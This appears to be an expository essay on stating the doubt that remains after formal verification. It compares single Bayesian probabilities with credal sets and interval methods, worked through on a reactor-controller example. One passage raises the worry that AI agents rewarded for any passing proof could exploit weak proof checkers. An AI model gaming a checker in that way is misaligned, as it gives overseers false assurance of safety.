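# Imprecise probabilities and credal sets for the doubt that remains in formally verified systems

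## What stays uncertain after a system has been proved correct

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a computer system behaves as intended. Engineers write a specification, which states the property they want, and a model, which describes the program and the machine it runs on in the same formal language. They then build a proof that the property follows from the model. A separate program, the proof checker, checks each step and rejects the proof if any step breaks the rules of the logic. Unlike testing, which tries some inputs, a proof covers every input the model allows.

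Formal verification was rare for decades because it took so much work. *Pre-QED* (Lim, Tu and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the method's best-known success, the operating-system kernel seL4, took roughly two person-years to build and twenty to verify. AI models have since sharply reduced that work. *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (Anthropic, 2026) describes how the company's model Claude proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries.

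A proof covers only a description of the system. *Verifying Device Drivers with Pancake* (2025) states that "no proof about a real-world artifact is ever fully complete and self-contained". Residual doubt is the uncertainty about a system's safety that remains after verification, and the people who license such systems or live next to them need a way to state it.

### How a verified system can still fail

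One example is a controller that guards a chemical reactor. Most of the time it only monitors a pressure sensor, but when the reading passes 80 bar, it must order two valves in the feed line to close. Closing either valve is enough to stop the reaction. Engineers have proved that the controller sends both orders within 50 milliseconds the first time the reading passes 80 bar after start-up. The proof checker has accepted their proof, but the reactor can still explode.

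One possibility is a proof error, meaning a fault in the proof, the proof checker or the tools that turn verified code into a running system. Suppose the engineers proved their theorem about the source code, but the compiler mistranslates a timer comparison and the chip sends its orders after five seconds. Real projects depend on many such tools. *From Rocq to Metal* (2026) presents verified firmware for a microcontroller much like this one, and its list of unverified parts includes two compilers, a virtual machine and the code that connects the program to the hardware.

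Faults have turned up both in the software that verified programs run on and in the software that checks their proofs. kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an attack on a compression library that AI agents had written and proved correct in Lean, a widely used proof assistant. After 105 million runs on mutated inputs, the attack had found no memory faults in the verified code, but it had found one in the Lean runtime, which every Lean program relies on. In July 2026, Lean's kernel, the core that checks every proof, turned out to be unsound. A malicious program could make it accept any statement (Lean, 2026). The developers' account, excerpted in skybrian-links' *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, traces the discovery to Ramana Kumar, who had published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a well-known claim about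 whole numbers.

A specification error is a mismatch between the property that was proved and the property that safety requires. The theorem about the reactor covers only the first time the pressure rises. Suppose the controller sets a flag when it shuts the plant down, and the restart procedure never clears the flag. The controller then does nothing the second time the pressure rises, even though the theorem is still true.

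Lim and colleagues built an example with the same flaw to criticize the 123-library project, which took its specifications from existing test programs. Their test program opens a data stream, reads from it once and closes it. A proof shows that the program never crashes on inputs up to 64 megabytes. But a user who reads 40 bytes twice from a 64-byte stream runs 16 bytes past the end of the data. Proof checkers do not catch this kind of error, because a misstated theorem passes as easily as a correctly stated one. *SoK* (2026), a survey of security tools for cryptographic proofs, therefore counts the theorem's wording among the things a user has to trust. According to Novaknown's *Machines Verify Claude's Riemann Hypothesis Proof That No Human Has Read* (2026), about 38 of the 290 machine-checked files that OpenAI released with its mathematics papers in October 2026 did not state the theorem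 the paper claimed.

The remaining possibility is a model error, a mismatch between the mathematical model used in the proof and the world in which the system runs. In the model, the sensor reading is within one bar of the pressure, but in the plant the thin pipe to the sensor clogs, and the reading sticks at 62 while the pressure climbs. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* is unusually explicit about such assumptions. The proofs assume that the hardware works to specification and that no other device overwrites the kernel's memory. The confidentiality proof also assumes that the model contains every channel through which information could leak, which the developers know is false because the proof leaves out timing.

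These categories overlap slightly. *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (2026) leaves side-channel leakage out of scope, which could count as either a missing property or missing physics. Still, the division matches how verifiers describe what they trust. Lim and colleagues find that the 123-library proofs depend on the theorem statements, the formal model of the processor and operating system, and the proof checker with the platform it runs on.

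Faulty models, assumptions and specifications seem to deserve more worry than bugs in the prover. When Matthias Schmalz asked the mailing list of the proof assistant Isabelle about soundness in January 2012, its creator, Lawrence Paulson, replied that he knew of no work spoilt by a bug in a prover, while "unrealistic models, incorrect axioms or proofs of irrelevant properties" had spoilt plenty. The developers of seL4 likewise tell worried readers to look at the assumptions first. In *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026), AI agents built verified checkers so that nobody had to trust the solvers, but the paper still ends with specifications as "the remaining risk".

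Mark Adams, who wrote a rival prover, objected in the same 2012 thread that contractors would be tempted to exploit weak checkers once proof became a business. The Lean bug fits that worry rather well, since only a deliberately malicious program triggered it. For an honest team, the checker is probably the smallest of the three risks. It is much less clear that this holds when developers reward an AI agent for any proof that passes.

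None of this gives a probability. The figure of 38 files out of 290 comes closest to a rate, but those files are about pure mathematics, which is very different from reactor control.

### Chance and ignorance

Engineers usually rate a system like the controller by its probability of failure on demand (pfd), the chance that it fails on a randomly chosen occasion when it is needed. The example's real counterpart is the primary protection system of Sizewell B, a British nuclear reactor that went through licensing in the early 1990s. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) recount in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* that the original requirement was a pfd no worse than 1 in 10,000. The industry's experts could not agree that the evidence supported it. After a review of the whole plant, which also had a simpler hardware backup system,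 the regulators accepted 1 in 1,000.

Software does the same thing every time in the same circumstances. The controller with the uncleared flag, for example, will always ignore the second rise in pressure. Its failures are random only because it is random which circumstances arise. Bishop and colleagues call this aleatory uncertainty, or uncertainty in the world, and the pfd measures it. Epistemic uncertainty is ignorance about the world. In this case, the engineers do not know whether the flag bug exists, so they do not know the pfd.

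If the proof is sound, the specification right and the model accurate, the controller never fails and its probability of failure on demand (pfd) is zero. If any of those conditions is false, the pfd could take almost any value. Most of the uncertainty left after a proof is therefore ignorance about whether the conditions hold, and people disagree about whether ignorance should be modelled with the same mathematics as chance.

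Bishop and colleagues treat the unknown probability of failure on demand (pfd) as a random variable P, with a density f that expresses how strongly an expert believes in each possible value. The probability that the next demand fails is then the mean of that distribution, E(P) = ∫ p f(p) dp, with p running from 0 to 1. This mean is a single, precise probability that combines chance with the expert's ignorance of the true pfd. They acknowledge that experts struggle to supply even one or two points of f, let alone the whole curve.

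Bradley (2019), in *Imprecise Probabilities*, describes the alternative. Randomness gets a single distribution, and ignorance gets a *set* of distributions.

### Credal sets

A credal set is a set of probability distributions, usually closed and convex, that are judged compatible with the evidence. Convex means that any mixture of two members is also a member, and closed means that the set includes its boundary. The lower probability of an event is the smallest value that any member gives it, and the upper probability is the largest. Imprecise probability is the general name for methods that use such sets or bounds instead of a single distribution.

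Suppose an assessor of the controller will commit only to the judgments that, on the next demand, the probability of a shutdown in time is between 0.97 and 0.99, and a late shutdown is at least as probable as no shutdown. These figures are far too low for a real plant, but they keep the arithmetic simple. The set of distributions that satisfy both judgments has four corners, and every other distribution in the set is a mixture of those four.

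| | In time | Late | Not at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corner 1 | 0.97 | 0.03 | 0 |
| Corner 2 | 0.97 | 0.015 | 0.015 |
| Corner 3 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0 |
| Corner 4 | 0.99 | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| Lower probability | 0.97 | 0.005 | 0 |
| Upper probability | 0.99 | 0.03 | 0.015 |

Reading down the columns gives the bounds. Failure means "late" or "not at all", so its probability ranges from 0.01 to 0.03. The upper probability of failure is always one minus the lower probability of success.

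Upper probabilities cannot be added like ordinary probabilities, however. Those of "late" and "not at all" sum to 0.045, well above the upper probability of failure, because no distribution in the set gives both outcomes their maximum probability. The three intervals also carry less information than the set they came from. The distribution 0.98, 0.006 and 0.014 fits within them, but it makes a late shutdown less probable than none, which the assessor had ruled out.

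Bradley interprets these bounds as betting prices. If a ticket pays $1 when the controller fails on the next demand, the lower probability is the most the assessor would pay for it, and the upper probability is the least the assessor would sell it for. With a precise probability, the two prices must be equal.

### Four intervals that look alike

Engineers already use several kinds of interval that are easy to confuse. A test record that Bishop and colleagues use, 4,602 demands without a failure, illustrates the differences. Like them, we assume that the test demands represent real operation and that the testers would notice every failure.

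A 99% frequentist confidence interval for the controller's probability of failure on demand (pfd) would run from 0 to 0.001. A system with a pfd of exactly 0.001 would survive 4,602 demands only about 1% of the time, since 0.999^4602 ≈ 0.01. An assessor who always used this method would therefore set the upper limit too low in at most about 1% of cases. The 99% describes the reliability of the method, not the probability that this controller's pfd is below 0.001.

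A credible interval does give that probability, but it requires a second-order distribution, meaning a single probability distribution over the possible values of the pfd. If we start by treating every value from 0 to 1 as equally probable and update on the test record, 99% of the resulting distribution lies below 0.001. These figures are almost identical to those of the confidence interval, which no doubt helps people confuse the two, but the 99% now depends on the starting distribution. The method also still gives a single probability of failure on the next demand, the mean of the distribution, which here is 1 in 4,604, or about 0.0002.

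A credal interval comes from updating a whole family of starting distributions instead of just one. Antonucci (2012), in *Imprecise Probability Theory*, gives a formula for this. After n failures in N demands, the probability that the next demand fails lies between n/(N + s) and (n + s)/(N + s), where s sets the weight of the starting distributions relative to the data. With s = 2, the controller's interval runs from 0 to 2/4,604, or about 0.0004. The equal-probability start from the previous paragraph belongs to this family, and its answer is the midpoint of the interval. However, the interval has no confidence level, and it gives no reason to think the middle is more probable than the ends.

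A bound proved inside a model does not depend on test records. Suppose the engineers add the two valves to their model, assuming that each sticks at most once in a hundred demands, independently of the other. They can then prove that both stick together at most once in 10,000 demands. Within the model this is certain. But if both valves in the real plant run off one air line, a failure of that line can disable them together and destroy the reactor, even though the theorem still holds in the model. The bound includes no allowance for model error unless somebody adds one.

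### Three answers and three tests

Bishop and colleagues note that nobody at Sizewell could say how confident the assessors were in the figure of 1 in 1,000 that the regulators finally accepted. Assessors can express such confidence in three broad ways. They can state one probability. They can state a lower and an upper probability, which can be derived from the few beliefs an expert will commit to. Or they can use words, typically inside an assurance case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

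Verbal descriptions of probability can be coarse when the probabilities are this small. Antonucci reproduces a table from the statistician Peter Walley that translates phrases into probability bounds. Its most extreme phrase for a rare event, "extremely unlikely", means a probability of at most 0.02, which is twenty times the pfd the Sizewell regulators accepted.

An answer is honest if it stays within what the evidence supports, so it can fail this test by claiming too much but not by claiming too little. It is useful if a regulator or plant owner can decide something with it. Antonucci gives a small example of how an answer can become less useful, in which a car brake fails if its pads fail or if three other parts all fail together. With a single probability for each part, the brake fails with probability 0.712. Replacing some of those probabilities with modest intervals gives a range of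 0.64 to 1, so failure is still more probable than not. If the lower bounds of two inputs drop from 0.8 to 0.7, the range becomes 0.49 to 1, and it is no longer certain that failure is more probable than not.

The test of information is how much the statement rules out, and whether a reader learns anything from it that a single number would not show. An interval from 0 to 1 is a vacuous bound, meaning that it excludes nothing. It would be an honest statement about any system, but it fails both of the other tests.

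## The case for a single probability

The main argument for stating doubt as one number is that people whose degrees of belief break the axioms of probability will make choices that are bad by their own standards. The mathematician Bruno de Finetti and the statistician Leonard Savage developed this consistency argument between the 1930s and the 1950s. Both treated a probability as one person's degree of belief.

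### Coherence

De Finetti's version uses bets. Suppose an assessor has to price two tickets, and must then buy or sell each at her price, as a trader chooses. One ticket pays $1 if the reactor controller fails on the next demand, and the other pays $1 if it works. She prices the first at 3 cents and the second at 99 cents. The trader can now sell her both for $1.02. Exactly one of them will pay out, so she loses 2 cents whatever the controller does. If her prices had added up to 98 cents, the trader could have bought both tickets from her and made the same profit.

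She avoids a guaranteed loss only if her prices add up to a dollar. By the same reasoning, a ticket on "late or not at all" must cost as much as a ticket on "late" plus a ticket on "not at all". De Finetti called prices coherent if no combination of bets at those prices guarantees a loss, and he proved that prices are coherent exactly when they obey the probability axioms.

Savage started from choices in general. One of his axioms requires a person to rank any two options or judge them equally good. Another implies that if the plant's owner would install a backup valve on learning that the controller has a bug, and also on learning that it has none, the owner should install the valve without knowing which is true. Savage proved that anyone who satisfies all the axioms acts as if they had a single probability for every event and chose the option with the best average outcome. Carr (2019),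 in *Imprecise evidence without imprecise credences*, further argues that if rational people always act as though their probabilities were precise, and beliefs are whatever best explains how people act, then sets of probabilities are a pointless complication.

However, both proofs assume precision. De Finetti's assessor has to use the same price for buying and selling, and Savage's owner has to rank every pair of options. An assessor who would buy the failure ticket at 1 cent, sell it at 3 and refuse to trade in between would give the trader no sure profit. The philosopher Adam Elga has argued for precision on the ground that such a person may turn down two bets that together guarantee a gain. Without a further argument like this, coherence requires only that single probabilities obey the axioms if you state them.

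De Finetti and Savage were less strict than some of their followers. According to Vicig and Seidenfeld's *Bruno de Finetti and Imprecision* (2011), de Finetti's remarks on imprecise probabilities were few and mostly critical, but he knew the theory only in an undeveloped form. Zappia argues in *De Finetti and Savage on the normative relevance of imprecise reasoning* that both men accepted that an interval of initial probabilities could sometimes matter to how people ought to reason, and was not always a failure to measure their beliefs properly.

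### One number for the wider calculation

The practical case for a single number is easier to make. Bishop and colleagues point out that an expert can "plug in" the mean of the distribution, E(P), to the safety case for a whole plant. If the pressure in the reactor passes 80 bar about once every two years, the probability of an explosion in the coming year is about half of E(P). The owner can compare that figure with the risk from a burst pipe, or with the same figure for a rival controller, and spend money where it reduces total risk most. Single numbers are also easy to score against what happens. Schoenfield (2017) argues in *The Accuracy and Rationality of Imprecise Credences* that anyone who judges beliefs by their accuracy must deny that imprecise beliefs are required.

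For a single demand, only the mean of the distribution matters. One assessor may be certain that the pfd is 1 in 5,000, while another sees a 1 in 5,000 chance that the controller never works and is otherwise sure that it always does. Both give the same probability of failure on the next demand. But if the controller then works, the second assessor becomes certain that it will never fail, while the first still puts the pfd at 1 in 5,000.

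A precise Bayesian has to keep the whole distribution of P, the system's unknown probability of failure on demand (pfd), and calculate a new number from it for each question. Bishop and colleagues warn that the probability of surviving m future demands must be calculated by averaging (1 − P)^m over that distribution, and that putting one cautious pfd into the formula gives the wrong answer.

### The calculation with 4,602 demands

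The record of 4,602 demands without a failure shows the method at work. Littlewood and Wright (1997), in *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software*, developed this kind of calculation to decide how long to test. The assessor starts, as before, with every pfd from 0 to 1 equally probable, which statisticians call a uniform or Beta(1,1) distribution. A controller with pfd p survives 4,602 independent demands with probability (1 − p)^4602. Bayes' theorem tells her to multiply the starting density by this quantity and rescale it so that the total probability is one. The result is

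f(p | 4,602 successes) = 4603 (1 − p)^4602.

This density gives the 99% probability that the pfd is below 0.001 (1 − 0.999^4603) and the mean pfd of 1/4604, or about 0.00022. With one demand every two years, that mean makes the probability of an explosion in the coming year about 1 in 9,200.

Other questions have equally definite answers. The probability of surviving the next m demands is 4603/(4603 + m), which is 82.2% for a thousand demands. Using only the mean would give 80.5%, a small error on the safe side. Using only the mean can also be too optimistic. If two plants run the same software and each faces one independent demand, squaring the mean gives only about half the probability that both controllers fail, because a high pfd at one plant means a high pfd at the other.

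The method also covers failed tests. After a failure, engineers will fix the fault and may want to start counting again from zero. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) recounts Littlewood and Wright's finding that it is more cautious to keep counting the failure and assume that the repair changed nothing. With no failures, 4,602 tests support 99% confidence that the controller will survive its next 46 demands, but with one failure, the same confidence takes 9,229 tests in total.

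All these figures depend on the tests being representative and every failure being detected, and either assumption can easily be false. If the testers restart the controller before every test, they will never see the bug that makes it ignore the second rise in pressure. A test rig that records whether the controller sent its orders, but not when, would pass a controller that sends them five seconds late. The calculation also requires the demands to be independent, given the pfd. Salako and Muhammad cite work in which small departures from independence significantly affected cautious estimates.

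A precise Bayesian can include doubt about these assumptions by averaging over it. Suppose that after the tests the assessor is 95% sure that they represented real operation. If they did not, she thinks they taught her nothing, so her mean pfd is still the 0.5 she started with. Her overall probability of failure is 0.95 × 0.00022 + 0.05 × 0.5, or about 1 in 40, and almost all of it comes from the 5% doubt. This is a strength of the approach, since even a small doubt about an assumption stays in the final figure. But the 0.5 is only a guess, and the final figure is nearly proportional to it.

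### Weak evidence and precise numbers

Critics object that assigning a precise probability implies more knowledge than one has. The philosopher James Joyce, whom Carr quotes, says that using even the least informative distribution amounts to pretending to have "lots and lots of information that you simply don't have".

Carr replies that this confuses a belief about an event with a belief about its chance. If a coin comes from a factory that makes coins of every possible bias, you can give heads a probability of 0.5 and still doubt that the coin is fair. Your doubt affects how you respond to evidence. Three heads in a row should raise your probability of heads on the next toss, whereas they would change nothing if you knew that the coin was fair. Philosophers call a probability resilient when it stays stable under new evidence.

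The same test distinguishes between assessors of the controller. Suppose three of them all give a 1 in 4,604 probability that it will fail on the next demand, and it then fails.

| Basis for the figure of 1 in 4,604 | Probability of another failure on the following demand |
|---|---|
| Certainty that this is the pfd | 1 in 4,604 |
| Uniform start and 4,602 successful tests | about 1 in 2,300 |
| A belief with the same mean but the weight of only 46 tests | about 1 in 47 |

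The third assessor has much weaker evidence than the second, and she expresses this with a wider distribution for the pfd, so she does not need an imprecise probability. Carr adds that an interval omits how probable she finds the different values inside it, which the distribution includes.

Carr also argues that the charge of arbitrariness applies to intervals. If the evidence is too vague to support a probability of exactly 0.5, it is hard to see how it could support an interval from exactly 0.2 to 0.8, rather than one ending at 0.80001. A defender of intervals could reply that the edges are blurred, and give less weight to probabilities near them. But the weighted average of those probabilities is a single probability, and the weights look very much like ordinary degrees of belief about which probability the evidence supports.

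I find this convincing as a defence of having precise beliefs, but less so as a defence of reporting only one number. The three assessors would put the same figure on a licence application, and the regulator could not tell them apart without seeing their distributions. Carr's view also doesn't help us choose the figure. When the evidence is unclear, Carr thinks a rational person should be unsure which probabilities are rational, and accepts that the theory cannot then specify them.

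### Where the starting distribution comes from

So the assessor needs a starting distribution. The traditional justification for a uniform one is the principle of indifference, which gives possibilities equal probability when you have no more reason to believe one than another. But the result depends on how you divide up the possibilities. On an ordinary scale, a pfd between 0.01 and 0.1 seems as probable as one between 0.1 and 0.19, because the ranges have the same width. On a scale of powers of ten, it seems as probable as one between 0.1 and 1.

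The philosopher Roger White defended the principle of indifference in 2010 by arguing that the contradiction arises before anyone assigns a probability. If the evidence supports the first range exactly as well as each of the other two, it must support those two equally. But that is absurd, because the range from 0.1 to 1 contains the range from 0.1 to 0.19 and much more. The error must therefore lie in at least one of the judgments of equal support, not in the principle. White also objected to intervals because new evidence can widen them whatever it turns out to be. *Impermissive Bayesianism* argues that White's defence of indifference fails. Even if the defence succeeds, an engineer still has to find out which judgment about the pfd is wrong.

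The uniform distribution is a strange choice for a verified controller. It makes the controller as likely to fail as to work on its first demand, and it gives zero probability to fault-freeness, the property of having no fault that could cause a safety failure in the intended use. Someone who has just seen a proof succeed would presumably give fault-freeness some probability. The choice matters because different starting beliefs lead to very different conclusions from the same 4,602 successful tests.

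| Starting belief about the pfd | Probability that the next demand fails, after the tests |
|---|---|
| Uniform from 0 to 1 | 1 in 4,604 |
| 10% zero, 90% uniform from 0 to 1 | about 1 in 2.4 million |
| 90% zero, 10% uniform from 0 to 1 | about 1 in 190 million |
| 90% zero, 10% exactly 1 in 10,000 | about 1 in 150,000 |

The last two assessors are equally confident that the controller is free of faults, but their answers differ by a factor of more than a thousand. With a uniform distribution, a faulty controller probably has a high pfd and would have failed early in the tests, so passing them all almost rules out faults. But a controller with a pfd of 1 in 10,000 would pass all 4,602 tests about 63% of the time. Coolen, Coolen-Schrijner and Rahrouh, in *Bayesian reliability demonstration for failure free periods*, likewise find that conclusions from tests without failures are generally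 very sensitive to the starting distribution.

The usual Bayesian reply is sensitivity analysis, which means repeating the calculation with other reasonable starting distributions to see whether the conclusion changes. If the regulator requires a mean pfd below 1 in 1,000, all four assessors in the table agree that the controller passes. If the requirement is 1 in a million, the choice of starting distribution determines whether it passes.

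A more thorough analyst would try every distribution that fits what the assessor believes, not just four. Salako and Muhammad do this for the uniform distribution. They keep only the probabilities it gives to three ranges of pfd (up to 1 in a million, from there to 1 in 10,000, and above that) and find the distribution with those same probabilities that gives the most pessimistic prediction for the controller. Under that distribution, the controller needs 46,861 successful tests instead of 4,602 to reach 99% confidence in the next 46 demands. The original calculation required about 42,000 fewer tests because it assumed that belief was spread evenly within each range. If the assessor divides the scale into finer and finer ranges, the worst case approaches the original answer.

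Sensitivity analysis here begins to resemble the rival view, imprecise probability. The distributions that match the three probabilities form a credal set, and the lowest and highest results they give are a lower and an upper probability. A precise Bayesian can still say that the set is only a check, and that the assessor's real belief is one distribution inside it. This is reasonable when every distribution in the set leads to the same decision. When the decisions differ, the assessor needs a reason to prefer one distribution, and the test record cannot be that reason because every distribution already accounts for the tests.

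## The case for intervals and sets of probabilities

When an assessor's evidence fits several distributions, the philosophers Isaac Levi and James Joyce and the statistician Peter Walley think she should refuse to choose one, because a belief should be no more definite than the evidence for it. Levi wrote that an exact number is sometimes "unwarranted and arbitrary", and Joyce called imprecise beliefs "the proper response to unspecific evidence". Elga quotes both in *Subjective probabilities should be sharp* before arguing against their view.

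Levi distinguished this from a problem of measurement, in which someone has an exact degree of belief about the controller but reports it badly because introspection is unreliable or the questionnaire is badly designed. He had in mind a person who knows her own mind perfectly and still has no exact degree of belief, because the evidence could not determine one. According to Bradley, both sides regard precision as an ideal. Defenders of single probabilities think people fall short of it because their reasoning ability is limited, while Levi's side thinks even a perfect reasoner would fall short when the evidence is poor.

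### Balanced evidence and missing evidence

Joyce's main argument compares two coins. Everyone knows the first is fair, and it has landed heads in about half of a hundred tosses. Nobody has tossed the second or knows anything about its bias. A precise Bayesian will normally give heads a probability of 0.5 for both. Joyce objects that the evidence about the first coin has weight, meaning there is a lot of it, whereas the evidence about the second is balanced only because there is none. A credal set separates the two cases by giving heads a probability of exactly 0.5 for the first coin and a range from 0 to 1 for the second.

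Carr is right that the two beliefs would respond differently to the next few tosses, but Bradley points out that this doesn't explain why someone would rather bet on the coin they know. In Daniel Ellsberg's 1961 version of the problem, an urn holds 30 red marbles and 60 that are blue or yellow in unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, and on "blue or yellow" than on "red or yellow". No single distribution fits both choices, because the first requires red to be more probable than blue, and adding yellow to each side cannot reverse that. In a credal set, red has a probability of 1/3 and blue can have any probability from 0 to 2/3, so a person who judges each bet by its lower probability will make both choices.

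Sets can therefore describe the preference, but that is weak evidence that the preference is rational. Bradley mentions two economists, Al-Najjar and Weinstein, who think people are applying a habit of suspicion towards anyone who offers them a bet. Some experiments also find the preference less often than its fame suggests.

An interval can also hide the difference between conflicting evidence and no evidence. If two equally reliable inspectors study the controller at length, and one reports a bug while the other reports none, the resulting interval might be as wide as if nobody had looked. Conflicting evidence therefore makes the width an unreliable measure of how much evidence there is, though Walley tentatively suggested using it as one.

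The argument is more convincing when there is no evidence about how two things are related. The earlier figure of 1 in 10,000 for both valves sticking was based on the assumption that they stick independently. If tests show only that each valve sticks once in a hundred demands, the probability that both stick could be anything from 0 to 1 in 100, and choosing a single figure would mean assuming a relationship that nobody has studied.

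Levi also applied the argument to groups. Suppose one expert gives a probability of 1/3 to a bug in the controller and 1/3 to a fault in its hardware backup, while a colleague gives 2/3 for each. Both regard the two faults as independent. If the regulator averages their distributions, each fault has a probability of 1/2, but the probability of both is 5/18 rather than 1/4, so the average contradicts the independence that both experts accepted. However, Levi's own credal sets are convex, so they contain this average. A precise Bayesian can also defend the 5/18, since an expert who is too pessimistic about the controller may well be too pessimistic about the backup.

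### Two prices instead of one

Walley dropped de Finetti's requirement that the assessor buy and sell at the same price. The assessor's lower probability is her highest buying price, and her upper probability is her lowest selling price. If these are 1 cent and 3 cents for the failure ticket, she will not trade at 2 cents. A precise bettor who values the ticket at 2 cents, by contrast, must want to buy at any lower price and sell at any higher one.

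Financial dealers also quote two prices. Part of the gap is their profit, but Bradley cites evidence that the gap also responds to uncertainty about how the asset will perform.

Declining to trade is different from being indifferent. If the assessor were indifferent between buying the ticket at 2 cents and keeping her money, a discount of a tenth of a cent would persuade her to buy, whereas an undecided assessor would still decline. Savage's axioms rule out this indecision, but Walley's side sees no reason why a rational person can't be undecided.

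Two conditions keep such prices consistent. The first is that they avoid sure loss, which means that no combination of trades at those prices guarantees that the assessor loses money. If her buying prices for "fails" and "works" add up to more than a dollar, as they did in de Finetti's example, she is certain to lose money when she buys both. They can add up to less than a dollar. Buying prices of 1 cent and 97 cents, for example, are safe because she has not offered to sell at those prices.

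Coherence is a stricter condition than avoiding sure loss. Suppose she would pay 0.5 cents for a ticket on "late" and 0.8 cents for a ticket on "not at all", but only 1 cent for a ticket on "fails", which pays in either case. These prices don't expose her to a certain loss, but she would pay 1.3 cents for the first two tickets together, which amount to the same bet as the third. Her prices are coherent only if each one is at least as high as the others imply. Antonucci treats incoherence as less serious than sure loss, since raising the price of the "fails" ticket to 1.3 cents repairs it.

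Walley called the process of working out these implied prices natural extension. The assessor states whatever judgments she is willing to make, and a computer searches all the distributions that satisfy them for the smallest and largest probability of the event in question. Coolen and Utkin, in *Imprecise Reliability*, recommend this to engineers because it works with whatever information they have and exposes contradictory judgments, which no distribution can satisfy together. The method also connects the bets to the credal sets, because buying prices are coherent exactly when they match the minimum expected values over some set of distributions.

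Elga objected that an assessor with two prices may turn down a guaranteed gain, but he has since acknowledged in an erratum that at least one rule for choosing with intervals forbids turning it down.

### Updating the whole set

To learn from evidence, the assessor discards any distribution in the set that gave the evidence zero probability, applies Bayes' theorem to each of the others, and takes the smallest and largest results as the new bounds. It matters that she updates the distributions and not just the bounds.

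The earlier four-cornered set for the controller shows why. Suppose the controller fails on the next demand, and the plant's first report leaves out whether the controller acted late or not at all. Every failure is late at corners 1 and 3, and half are late at corners 2 and 4. The probability that the controller acted late therefore lies between 0.5 and 1.

Suppose a colleague has seen only the published bounds, 0.005 to 0.03 for "late" and 0 to 0.015 for "not at all". These allow a distribution with 0.005 for "late" and 0.015 for "not at all", so the colleague's interval runs from 0.25 to 1. The bounds omit the judgment that a late shutdown is at least as probable as no shutdown. An assessor who expects others to update on her work should give them the set, or the judgments that produced it.

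### A prior with room for error

One way to build a set is to start with a single prior and allow for the possibility that it is partly wrong. Statisticians call this contamination. If π₀ is the base prior and ε is a small number, the set contains every distribution of the form

(1 − ε)π₀ + εq,

where q can be any distribution at all.

Suppose the assessor's base prior is 90% on a pfd of zero and 10% spread evenly from 0 to 1, and she sets ε at 5%. Before any tests, the probability of fault-freeness lies between 0.855 and 0.905. After 4,602 successful demands, the base prior alone gives a probability of failure on the next demand of about 1 in 190 million, as before, while the contaminated set gives a range from about 1 in 200 million to 1 in 218,000. Nearly all of the upper bound comes from the 5% weight on q. In the worst case, q puts all of its probability on a pfd of about 1 in 4,500,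 which is low enough for the system to have a fair chance of passing the tests and high enough to make a later failure a real risk.

The upper bound is nearly 900 times the original answer, which shows how much the original depended on the exact shape of the prior. However, somebody has to choose ε. Reducing it to 1% lowers the upper bound to about 1 in 1.1 million, and the assessor cannot determine from any test record which value of ε to use.

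### The imprecise Dirichlet model

Contamination requires a base prior. In the 1996 paper that introduced the imprecise Dirichlet model, Walley wanted a method for people who had no prior information at all. For a controller that either works or fails, the model uses beta distributions, the family to which the uniform distribution belongs. Their density is proportional to

p^(st − 1) (1 − p)^(s(1 − t) − 1),

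where t is the mean and s is the weight of the prior relative to the data. The assessor fixes s and lets t take every value between 0 and 1. Before the first test, the probability of failure on the next demand is therefore anywhere from 0 to 1.

After n failures in N demands, each distribution has a mean of (n + st)/(N + s). Letting t approach 0 and 1 gives the earlier bounds, n/(N + s) and (n + s)/(N + s). Bernard (2006), in *The Imprecise Dirichlet Model*, interprets s as the number of extra, unseen observations, which are all successes at the lower bound and all failures at the upper bound. With s = 2, the controller's record of 4,602 successes gives an upper bound of 2/4,604, about 0.00043 or 1 in 2,300. If the controller had failed on one of those demands, the interval would run from 1/4,604 to 3/4,604.

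Walley's main argument for the imprecise Dirichlet model was that conclusions should not depend on how the analyst divides up the possible outcomes. A uniform prior over "works" and "fails" gives a failure probability of 1/4,604 after the tests. If the analyst splits failure into "late" and "not at all" and uses a uniform prior over the three outcomes, the probability is 2/4,605. This split alone almost doubles the failure probability. The imprecise Dirichlet model gives the same interval either way.

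But the answer depends on s. If s is close to 0, a single successful demand makes the assessor almost certain that the controller never fails, while if s is extremely large, she learns almost nothing from any realistic number of tests. Bernard explains that s is the number of observations needed to halve the width of the initial interval, so with s = 2 the width shrinks from 1 to 0.5 after two demands. Walley recommended an s of 1 or 2, partly because the results then agree with standard frequentist methods. The following figures assume that no demand has failed.

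| s | Upper probability of failure on the next demand, after 4,602 demands | Lower probability that the pfd is below 0.001, after 4,602 demands | Demands needed for an upper probability of 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 4,603 | 99% | 9,999 |
| 2 | 1 in 2,302 | 94% | 19,998 |
| 4 | about 1 in 1,150 | 68% | 39,996 |

With s = 1, the lower probability in the middle column exactly matches the 99% of the frequentist confidence interval. This is a reasonable argument for s = 1, at least for people who already trust confidence intervals, but it rests on convention, and nothing about a reactor controller determines s. The choice of s is easier to inspect than the choice of a whole prior, because s is a single number and it is obvious which direction is more cautious.

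A worse defect of the Dirichlet model, for a verified controller, is that it does not use the proof. Its upper bound of 1 in 2,300 is almost a hundred times the bound from the contaminated prior, because that prior included a strong belief that the controller has no faults. The Dirichlet interval suits an assessor who has seen only the test record.

### How engineers have used these methods

Some engineers adopted intervals because experts found them easier to supply. In *Imprecise probabilities based on generalized intervals for system reliability assessment*, Wang credits Coolen and Newby with showing in 1994 that prior information is easier to collect when experts can give a range of probabilities.

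Much of the later work concerns test records without failures. *On Zero-Failure Testing for Bayesian High-Reliability Demonstration* (Coolen and Coolen-Schrijner, 2006) argues that such records are realistic for critical systems, because a failure in testing would lead to a redesign. *On probabilistic safety assessment in the case of zero failures* (Coolen, 2006) analyzes them with nonparametric predictive inference, which needs no prior and assumes little more than that future demands will resemble past ones. After such a record, this method gives the same interval for the next demand as the Dirichlet model with s = 1.

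The lower bound is then always zero. Coolen and Utkin interpret such a zero as a lack of strong evidence that the event can happen, and they advise basing safety decisions on the upper probability of an accident.

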